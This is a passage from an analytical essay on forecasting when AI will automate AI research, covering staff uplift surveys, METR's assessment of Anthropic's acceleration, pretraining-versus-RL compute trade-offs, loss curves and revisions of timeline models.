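The remaining evidence comes from surveys. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of about 4 in April 2026, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. Uplift minus one therefore grew 12-fold, or 3.6 doublings, one every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model at the time, Mythos Preview, was ahead of the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again to 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

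The group accepts that staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the bias is growing. That is true if staff overstate uplift *minus one* by a constant factor. If they instead overstate uplift itself by 20%, the true figures were about 1.04 and 3.3, and uplift minus one grew 56-fold. If the true uplift was below 1 at the start, as in METR's first experiment, no doubling time exists. Because uplift minus one starts so close to zero, its trend depends heavily on the first estimate, which staff had little reason to make carefully.

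METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which cited an earlier staff survey, and objected to the survey's sample size, the wording and detail of its questions, and its reliance on people to judge their own speed. Redwood Research, which studies AI risk, asks Anthropic in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* to publish its survey question and say how long people spent answering it. Redwood says it would radically shorten its forecasts if it believed the 4x figure. METR (2026) reports that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. METR's own survey asks separately about speed and the value of the work, because someone who finishes twice as many tasks may be choosing tasks that matter less.

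Outside estimates are lower. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI sped up research engineers by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of 2026, and about 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos. Greenblatt's private estimate for all AI research labour was 1.7, which Kokotajlo also took into account.

Company records avoid the problem of self-assessment, but they count code, not progress. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company considers this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a July 2026 note for METR (2026), Kwa tries to convert it:

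U = M^w

If AI multiplies researchers' code output by M, and they spend a share w of their time coding, their total output rises by a factor of U = M^w. With M = 8 and w = 0.5, U is about 2.8, even if AI helps with nothing except code. U is 1.9 if w is 0.3 and 4.3 if w is 0.7. The formula assumes that more code can partly make up for a lack of other work. If researchers need code and ideas in fixed proportions, eight times as much code would raise their total output by much less.

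Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long each accepted change by 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's public coding tool, would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of work by this estimate, up from 2% a year earlier. This is good evidence that AI is speeding up their work more than before, but Epoch AI treats the estimated hours as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something else.

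Together, these sources are compatible with an uplift of about 1.5 to 4 in mid-2026, which in the simple model corresponds to about 1.2 to 2.4 OOMs for the Automated Coder.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

An uplift figure does not measure how much faster a company's models improve. METR investigated this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute and staffing, and made about 15 employees available for interviews. METR took no payment and did not test the unreleased models itself.

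According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about how benchmark task difficulty varies give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the ratio to 1.4.

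Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress could explain the public models alone, but that the unreleased internal models make this explanation hard to sustain. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could still make the change in pace look larger than it is, and Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks.

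METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors besides AI mattered in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for most of the effect, "perhaps" 80%. This is the least certain number in the assessment. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind that guess. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and the analysis of bottlenecks, which a forecaster would need to estimate S and v. METR also says that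 much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations.

The result is still worth taking seriously, because METR had seen the hidden evidence and had little to gain from exaggerating. Anthropic's own figures also support it. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic denied that AI had doubled the pace of research, but the private version contained an indicator from which METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration.

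Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. This is about 2^0.8, the speedup from AI if it accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Even Kokotajlo's settings in August had given less than a 4% chance of so large a factor by November, and all the group's forecasters moved their dates earlier.

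### From the pace of progress to the compute requirement

A company reaches the compute requirement sooner if research moves faster. The faster pace also changes the estimate of the requirement itself, because AI must already be doing a lot of research to speed it up that much.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who did not take part in METR's investigation, estimates how much AI must speed up research labour to double the overall pace of AI progress. Only the software part of effective compute has sped up, so doubling the overall pace requires software to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the gain in software progress. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a gain of 2 to 3 times, so labour must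 speed up 4 to 9 times. Ideas are also running out faster than before, so she thinks the speed-up now needed may be about 10 times. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

Cotra describes people working ten times faster, which would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many people, because extra people get in one another's way and wait for one another's results. Kwa's 1 / (1 − f) is a multiple of the number of people. In the AI Futures Model, n times as many coders produce a speed-up of √n, so squaring Cotra's labour speed-up gives the equivalent multiple of people, which corresponds to an automation share on Kwa's curve. The table shows the results for METR's central estimate and both ends of its range. The calculations attribute 80% of the acceleration to AI, use Kwa's growth rates as the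 baseline, and make no allowance for ideas running out.

| Anthropic's pace relative to its past | Labour speed-up | Equivalent increase in staff | Automation share in Kwa's model | OOMs left to 99% (1/v = 2.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.9 | 3.5-fold | 72% | 4.5 |
| 2 times | 4.8 | 23-fold | 96% | 1.9 |
| 3 times | 10.5 | 110-fold | 99% | 0 |

Kwa's middle values from January imply that about 5.4 OOMs would have remained in October 2026. METR's central estimate would lower that by 3.5 OOMs, and even the low end of its range would lower it by nearly 1 OOM.

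If the pace really has tripled, at least one step in this estimate is wrong, because the bottom row implies that AI does 99% of research at Anthropic, and nobody thinks it does. The middle row is also hard to reconcile with METR's observation that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human direction, though staff told METR of "signs of life".

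One possible explanation is that AI caused less than 80% of the acceleration. If it caused half, a doubled pace would imply a roughly 3-fold labour speed-up, a roughly 8-fold staff increase and a share of 88%. Another is that AI also saves experiment compute, for example by finding bugs before a run starts or making test runs more efficient. Labour would then need to speed up less than Cotra estimates. Benchmark scores may also have risen faster than the ability to do research, because companies can train models more easily on well-specified tasks than on open-ended ones.

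Experiment compute could also limit how far the speed-up goes. A researcher who prepares ten experiments in the time one used to take still has to wait for chips to run them. In Kwa's simulations that reach 99% by about 2030, each coder, human or AI, has much less compute than today. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is evidence against an early limit, but the analysis behind it is among the material Anthropic removed.

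AI may do most research tasks while people still do the few that determine whether the rest are worth doing, such as choosing what to try next. Kwa's model assumes that, as effective compute grows, automation of these last tasks will follow the same logistic curve as the tasks before them. It doesn't model research taste separately because Kwa regards early taste as continuous with the planning that coding already involves. If taste improves more slowly than coding, extrapolating from today's uplift underestimates the compute needed for a Superhuman AI Researcher, though the estimate for an Automated Coder could still be about right.

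## Pretraining and reinforcement learning as routes to research ability

Whether AI learns to do the last few research tasks may depend on how a company divides its training compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL). Estimates so far add the two together, although compute gives different returns in each. This mattered little while RL used about 1% of a training run's compute, but in July 2025 xAI indicated that it had used about as much compute for Grok 4's RL as for its pretraining.

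### What each stage teaches

In pretraining, a model learns from every token, and the pretraining loss measures how well it has learned. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the model reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical p of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47%.

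According to the DeepMind formula that the Direct Approach uses, ten times as much pretraining compute removes about 30% of the excess loss, which is the part of the loss that a perfect predictor would not have. The improvement is broad because the pretraining text covers nearly everything people write about. As Raschka summarizes it, pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model use it.

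In RL, a model may write thousands or millions of tokens before it learns whether it succeeded. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, compares how much information models get from RL and from pretraining in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). One token of text carries at most about 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits once the model can guess most of what comes next. A pass-or-fail task gives the model at most one bit. In 2025, solving a hard mathematics problem took more than 10,000 tokens, and a programming task of an hour or two could take about a million. On such long tasks, RL gives a model roughly a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining does.

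Ord warns against reading too much into this ratio. A developer can give partial credit, which carries more than one bit. Some bits are also more useful than others. Knowing whether an attempt worked is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a stranger's online comment is of very little use.

He suggests that RL's successes are deep but narrow. DeepMind's Go program became far better than any person at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe, and training a program on one Atari game usually made it harder to train on another. GPT-3 and GPT-4, by contrast, had many abilities that surprised even the people who released them.

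Some benchmark results fit this view. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies started relying more on RL. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because RL had not focused on tasks with this setup.

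### The million-fold increase in RL

In October 2025, Ord estimated how much an order of magnitude (OOM) more RL compute improves a model. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The charts plot scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, against RL compute and against the compute used to answer each question. Using 100 times as much compute to answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. A later chart for OpenAI's o3 showed a rise from 26% to 88% over four OOMs of RL compute.

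Ord concludes that RL compute must grow by about twice as many orders of magnitude as run-time compute to produce the same gain. Earlier studies had found that using 1,000 times as much run-time compute gives about the same gain as using 100 times as much training compute, which was roughly the increase from one GPT generation to the next. On these estimates, matching a GPT generation's gain through RL alone would take about a million times as much RL compute.

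Companies had already made an increase of about that size, at little cost. The next table extends the shares of RL that Ord considers plausible for o1 and o3. He estimates that every row represents about the same improvement.

| RL compute as a share of pretraining compute | Total, relative to pretraining alone | Growth in the total for this tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (o1) | 1.01 | 1% |
| 10% (o3) | 1.1 | 9% |
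| 100% (Grok 4) | 2 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2-fold |

Ord estimated that RL compute had grown about a million-fold while total training compute had at most doubled. Once RL takes as much compute as pretraining, another million-fold increase in RL would multiply total training compute by about 500,000. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase in RL without a large increase in the total, after which progress would depend more on letting models run for longer when in use.

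A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* draws a similar conclusion about METR's time-horizon trend. If horizons grew faster after 2024 because RL was catching up with pretraining, the speedup is a one-time gain that brings the older trend forward by less than a year.

The arithmetic on how much compute RL needs is hard to dispute, but later progress does not fit the view that RL compute was the main source of the gains. OpenAI's GPT-4o could do tasks of about ten minutes, and GPT-5 could do tasks of more than two hours. The time horizon doubled about 3.6 times while RL compute grew by roughly six OOMs, or 1.7 OOMs per doubling. By late 2026, the best models had horizons of about a work-week, another 4.3 doublings. At the same rate, these would have taken about seven more OOMs of RL compute, and no company had enough chips for that. Developers must have found better RL methods,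 improved pretraining or used more compute at run time.

### What ten times the effective compute buys

Greenblatt is more optimistic about the returns. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he guesses that ten times the effective compute lets a company run three times as many copies of an AI, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) more able. Here an SD measures how much ability varies among people in a profession. About a sixth of them are more than one SD above average, and about 2% are more than two above.

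Greenblatt checks the figure against tests that people also take. GPT-4 scored about one SD higher than GPT-3.5 on average, with gaps of 0.5 SD on the SAT and 1.2 SD on the LSAT, and he estimates that it had 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute. On the AIME and on Codeforces, a programming competition, OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 were each about one SD better than the model before. OpenAI reported that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the step from o1-preview to o1 was probably similar. He says the result has "huge error bars".

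Greenblatt's finding for the o-series seems to conflict with Ord's estimate. If GPT-4's gain is typical, a GPT generation of two OOMs adds about 1.3 to 2 SDs. If the same gain takes six OOMs of RL, as Ord estimates, each OOM of RL adds 0.2 to 0.3 SDs, a fifth to a third of what Greenblatt finds. But the GPT-4 figure comes from general examinations, and the o-series figure comes from mathematics and programming contests, the kinds of task companies chose for RL. An OOM of RL may therefore add a full SD on tasks close to the training and much less elsewhere. The o-series models also improved by thinking for longer, which Greenblatt's comparison includes in the gain.

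A computer can check the results of much AI research, as it can in a programming contest, so the o-series figure should probably get more weight in estimating what RL will do for an Automated Coder (AC). The lower figure may be the better guide for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which also has to decide what is worth trying.

Greenblatt's scale also gives a rough estimate of the effective compute needed to cover part of the distance between these milestones. He puts the typical researcher at an AI company about 1.5 SDs above the middle of the wider field and the best few at about 4.5. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, going from the typical researcher to the best takes about 2.5 OOMs of effective compute. This assumes that AI ability rises evenly on a scale of human ability, although an AI can be far above the human range at one part of a job and below it at another.

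### The loss curves of late 2026

Until November 2026, outsiders could not tell how much of this progress came from pretraining, because companies kept their losses secret. Then OpenAI's chief scientist published them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He wants companies to compare losses and use them to set shared safety standards.

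The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that they had not trained on. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the loss then changed little through GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

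In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how they fit the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

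Most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 therefore did not show up in its pretraining loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the gain came from RL. If this is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 15 points a year, the 22-point gap equals about a year and a half of progress across the industry. On Ord's figures, o3's RL added only about 10% to its training compute.

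Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 with his company's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that the loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Techkoll reports his observation that large-scale RL produced big gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index with almost no change in loss, so a company could stay under a limit on loss while its models kept improving.

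METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable.

#### Doubts about the measurement

Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact. OpenAI measured the loss on code, and recent models train on more code, so they may have improved on this test more than on text in general. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but raises two other concerns. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which changes the average loss per token, and OpenAI says its test set is small.

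Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, offers some evidence on whether the choice of code matters. He tested 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion weights. He measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model on web text, code and other data, adjusting for differences in how models split text into tokens. The choice of data hardly changed his results. This weakens Ord's objection, though the open models' developers may have added code to their training data more evenly than OpenAI did.

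The sudden fall may also have a mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Anthropic's curve bends less sharply, as one would expect if Anthropic had no such backlog. A few more data points in 2027 would help settle this.

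#### From loss to effective compute

Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better methods. Effective compute counts both, and the DeepMind formula can roughly convert the fall in loss into effective compute. In that formula, the excess loss, meaning the loss above the lowest that any model could reach, shrinks by about 30% per OOM. The result therefore depends on the lowest reachable loss on OpenAI's test data, which nobody knows, though it must be below the 0.68 to 0.70 that OpenAI expects to reach.

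| Lowest possible loss | OOMs from GPT-4 (0.91) to a loss of 0.76 | OOMs from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.65 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

OpenAI reached 0.76 in 2026, about three years after GPT-4. Forecasters who assume that effective compute grows by 1.1 OOMs a year would have expected growth of more than three OOMs by then, which is more than any row in the table shows. The table is only a rough guide because its formula comes from 2022 models trained on web text, but it suggests that much of what forecasters call growth in effective compute happened after pretraining.

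An experiment on public methods also points to slower progress in pretraining. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the recipes and text datasets published each year from 2019 to 2025 and compared them on ten easy tests. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model designs and training procedures cut it 3.7-fold. If these gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, well below the threefold or sixfold a year that forecasters assume for software as a whole. However, the experiment's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of a commercial run, and companies keep their best data and methods secret.

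#### Why the capability scores did not bend

METR found no break in OpenAI's scores in early 2026 on either the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own index. It had expected them to rise faster from then, as they should if a lower loss means a more intelligent model. In a note published on December 5, according to Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that the main source of OpenAI's progress had changed. On this account, its models learned before 2026 to make better use of long chains of thought while the loss stayed flat, and since then a lower loss has accounted for more of the gain. METR describes the note as a hypothesis that has had less review than its reports.

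To estimate how much progress comes from pretraining, Ivanov fitted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to its loss and its release date. For models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. So about 52% of the progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) came from something other than a lower loss, such as RL or longer thinking. He isn't sure that this applies to the leading companies' models.

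The curves also bear on METR's finding that Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast after October 2025. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of OpenAI's scores had similarly doubled in 2024, when AI could not yet have helped much with research. Anthropic may therefore have had the same one-time gain from large-scale RL a year later. In that case, AI's help explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks, and the figure of 1.9 OOMs to 99% automation, calculated from METR's central estimate, is too low. However, RL can't explain why Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, so at least part of the company's progress sped up for another reason.

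### The requirement when the stages differ

Ord's exchange rate makes it possible to calculate how much the choice of stage matters. If an OOM of RL is worth a third of an OOM of pretraining, a model's ability grows as

log₁₀ P + ⅓ log₁₀ Q

where P is pretraining compute and Q is RL compute. Suppose that a company now spends equal amounts on both and that a milestone is one GPT generation away, which is two OOMs of pretraining.

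| What the company scales up | Pretraining | RL | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 100-fold | none | 50-fold (1.7 OOMs) |
| RL only | none | 1,000,000-fold | 500,000-fold (5.7 OOMs) |
| Both equally | 32-fold | 32-fold | 32-fold (1.5 OOMs) |

Scaling only RL takes four orders of magnitude more compute than scaling both pretraining and RL, a gap larger than most disagreements about the inputs to the time-horizon method. The formula omits software improvements, which could come faster in RL because large-scale RL is newer. It also assumes that pretraining and RL can substitute for each other.

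#### If research engineering comes mainly from RL

The requirement is then an amount of RL compute, which recent trends may understate. While RL grew from almost nothing, horizons lengthened quickly and total training compute hardly changed. From now on, using ten times as much RL will make the whole training run nearly ten times as large. If RL's early growth explains why horizons have lengthened faster since 2024, the older rate of 0.6 OOMs of effective compute per doubling of the horizon is a better guide than the recent rate of 0.35. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a work-year would then take about 60 times as much compute as at the recent rate.

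The evidence so far is against a return to the earlier compute requirements. Time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026, more than a year after Grok 4. But RL is getting harder because longer tasks give less feedback for the same amount of work, and better software may not fully offset this. A model that practised on month-long projects would get about one bit of feedback for each month of work. Developers could break the projects into steps and reward each step, if someone can tell whether a step was good.

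#### If it comes mainly from pretraining

A forecaster could then track the loss and estimate the level at which AI can do research. OpenAI encourages this approach. It links a loss of about 0.76 to its models' first groundbreaking results in mathematics, expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks a similar burst of advances in pretraining methods is conceivable as soon as 2027. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the pace since February 2026, but more than three years at the earlier pace.

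This case looks wrong for engineering. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes, while GPT-5 had nearly the same loss and a time horizon of more than two hours. Loss has also predicted particular abilities poorly. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. One success in mathematics is weak evidence of what will happen at a loss of 0.69, because RL works well in mathematics, as it does in programming.

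Research taste is more likely to depend mostly on pretraining. It may take months to learn whether an experiment was worth running, and even then people may disagree, so there are few clear rewards for reinforcement learning. A model may have to learn this judgement from the large amount of text in which people explain their choices.

#### If it takes both

It may be that neither stage can replace the other. Reaching the milestone then takes at least P\* of pretraining and at least Q\* of RL, and the requirement is their sum:

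R = P\* + Q\*

The sum of pretraining and RL compute is at most twice the larger of the two, so the larger one gives the total requirement to within 0.3 OOMs. If an Automated Coder needed 10²⁸ FLOP of pretraining and 10³⁰ of RL, more pretraining would not help, and a company that divided its compute equally would need 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP in total instead of 1.01 × 10³⁰.

This case fits the evidence best for research as a whole. RL alone greatly improved OpenAI's models on programming tasks, but Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, and METR's researchers judged none of the tests that models designed for them to be useful. In Ivanov's data, about half the progress came from lower loss and half from everything else. If this case holds, extrapolating total effective compute is reliable only while companies keep both stages growing in the proportions that the milestone needs. Between GPT-4 and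 GPT-5.2, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved while its later training improved a lot, and its models' scores rose throughout. A forecaster who tracked only total effective compute could have missed an approaching limit from pretraining, if there was one.

The Automated Coder probably depends more on RL, since computers can check most code, and the Superhuman AI Researcher probably more on pretraining.

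### Compute used when the model runs

Much of what RL teaches a model is how to use a longer chain of thought. The first reasoning models wrote about 30 times as many tokens per answer as the models they were built from, and Ord attributes most of their improvement to this. The extra tokens require more compute each time the model is used, instead of in one training run. A company could therefore partly replace training compute with run-time compute, so R is a range of combinations of the two, and a single figure for R must assume some amount of thinking.

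In the studies that Ord relies on, using 1,000 times as much run-time compute is equivalent to using 100 times as much training compute. Epoch AI's GATE model assumes a less favourable rate, with the same increase in run-time compute equivalent to about 32 times as much training compute. If a company could afford to run the model for 1,000 times as long, a milestone that takes 10³⁰ FLOP of training with ordinary run-time compute would take 10²⁸ FLOP at the first rate and 3 × 10²⁸ at the second.

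One of the developers of the AI Futures Model objects that run-time compute does not replace training compute at a single rate. On tasks of about ten minutes, GPT-4o could match GPT-5 at a somewhat lower cost. On two-hour tasks, GPT-4o's success rate stopped improving before it reached GPT-5's, however much computation it used. Run-time compute helps a weaker model less as tasks get harder. Automating research involves long tasks, so the reduction from 10³⁰ to 10²⁸ is probably too generous.

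The definition of the milestone also limits how far longer thinking can substitute for training compute. Because an Automated Coder may use only 5% of a company's compute, an AI that matched the human coders by thinking 1,000 times as long might not qualify. The same developer gives the example of a company that can reproduce an Automated Coder's abilities at great expense in 2031 but does not have an actual Automated Coder until 2035. Someone who asks when AI *could* do the research, at any price, should therefore use a lower training requirement than the AI Futures Project does.

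People disagree about how much recent progress depended on spending more on inference. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes one side. A comment on the post proposes checking whether the cost of running a model on METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon does. If it does, AI is becoming more expensive relative to the people it would replace. Costs at a fixed level of ability have fallen quickly. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 needed about a fifth as many tokens as Sonnet 4.5, released about two months earlier, to reach the same high score on a programming benchmark, at 1 to 1.7 times the price per token.

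Training and run-time compute are also becoming harder to account for separately. The FLOP a model uses to think about a practice task during RL count as training compute, so if each attempt is 30 times as long, the same number of attempts uses about 30 times as much. If one company trained on many short tasks and another on a few long ones, they could report the same training compute but end up with models that differ in how long a project they can finish.

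## How the estimates changed from 2020 to 2026

Forecasters have revised nearly every estimate described so far, usually towards earlier dates. They can revise a date without changing the compute requirement. Some revisions came from switching to an easier or harder milestone, some from new evidence, and some from rebuilding the model. Occasionally a forecaster applied an old requirement to a later year's algorithms, which changes its meaning even though nothing new was discovered.

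### Cotra's 2022 update

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised the chance of it by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her first-ranked reason was a new milestone. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, because much faster AI research would soon produce an AI that could do the rest. For example, if automated developers made the field ten times as fast, an AI scientist that would have taken ten years to build would take one.

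The new milestone lowered the model size and horizon length in her formula. An AI that works in one field can be smaller than one that works in all of them, and AI development suits training on short examples. She had assumed long horizons because she thought a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as a person does. She had seen little evidence since 2020 that developers could train this ability without a lot of compute, but she dropped the requirement because an AI might speed up AI research enormously without it.

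Cotra also gave significant weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one subjective second. Her short-horizon anchor had a median horizon of 32 seconds and median compute of about 10³¹ FLOP. Compute is proportional to the horizon, so one second implies roughly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, the figure Kokotajlo used in 2021.

A commenter objected that automating the researchers would help much less than Cotra assumed, because AI research is also limited by compute. Progress on MATH and MMLU, two benchmarks where AI had beaten forecasters' expectations, came from fairly simple techniques and a lot of compute. If the commenter is right, the lower compute requirement could still be enough for an AI that does AI research, but that AI would take longer to transform anything else.

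Most of Cotra's other changes concerned the supply of compute. For example, she found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as many FLOP in 2020 as she had assumed.

The DeepMind researchers' 2022 formula pushed Cotra's estimate up. It implied that training data should grow in proportion to the number of weights, whereas she had assumed slower growth. She bases the model's size on the brain, so more data per weight means more compute. Another commenter replied that companies can still train models the old way, so a better way can only reduce the compute needed. That is true for methods that start from a pretraining loss the model must reach, such as the Direct Approach, and the formula lowered the requirement there.

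### Davidson's model with new inputs

Davidson's 2023 model used a harder milestone than Cotra's, which raised the compute requirement by one order of magnitude. It also accounted for AI speeding up its own development. The second change had a larger effect on the date, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043.

In 2025, John Crox reran the model with Epoch AI's data for the years since 2020. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra and Davidson had expected software to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI measured about 200%. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year rather than 3.6-fold. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and Cotra's medium-horizon requirement is 11 orders of magnitude higher. Companies would reach that requirement in about 20 years at 3.6-fold growth, and in less than 11 years at 10.7-fold growth. The faster growth moves the date from 2040 to 2031 with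 no change in the requirement.

Crox also lowered the requirement for full automation, to about 2 × 10³² FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude less than Davidson's 10³⁶. He started from his estimate that the best AI systems of late 2024 had about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He then kept Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes about six orders of magnitude more compute.

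Faster growth alone moved the model's date from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032. Together they moved it to late 2028, and the average over Crox's scenarios was 2030. The growth rates are measured, but the whole reduction in the requirement depends on the 2.5%, a guess that Crox admits is hard to ground in data.

Epoch AI's GATE model, published the same year, in effect raised the requirement, but only because it reused Cotra's estimate with a 2025 base year.

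### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario of the next few years in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, trains a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 200 times as much as GPT-4. It automates coding and then reaches superintelligence, all within about a year. The coding forecast came from a forecasting model that extended METR's time-horizon trend and roughly adjusted for AI's help with research. With middle settings, it predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028.

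The group's single most likely year was 2027, which many readers mistook for its median. The median was later because the distribution had a long tail of later dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explains that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Lifland's median was 2030.

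Eight months later, the group's new model predicted that full coding automation would take three to five years longer than the old one had predicted. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder became late 2029 and Lifland's became early 2032. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the later dates came mainly from less optimistic assumptions about the period when AI does only part of the work, and this change affected the group's views more than any new evidence had.

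An example shows why that period matters. Suppose people working without AI would take six years to develop an Automated Coder. If AI's help doubles their average pace, they would take three years. If it raises their average pace by only 20%, they would take five. The Automated Coder requires the same amount of effective compute in both cases.

The milestone also changed from the superhuman coder to the easier Automated Coder, which should have made the forecast date earlier. Lifland then added about a year and a half to the model's median to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. He had made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 model and was glad he had.

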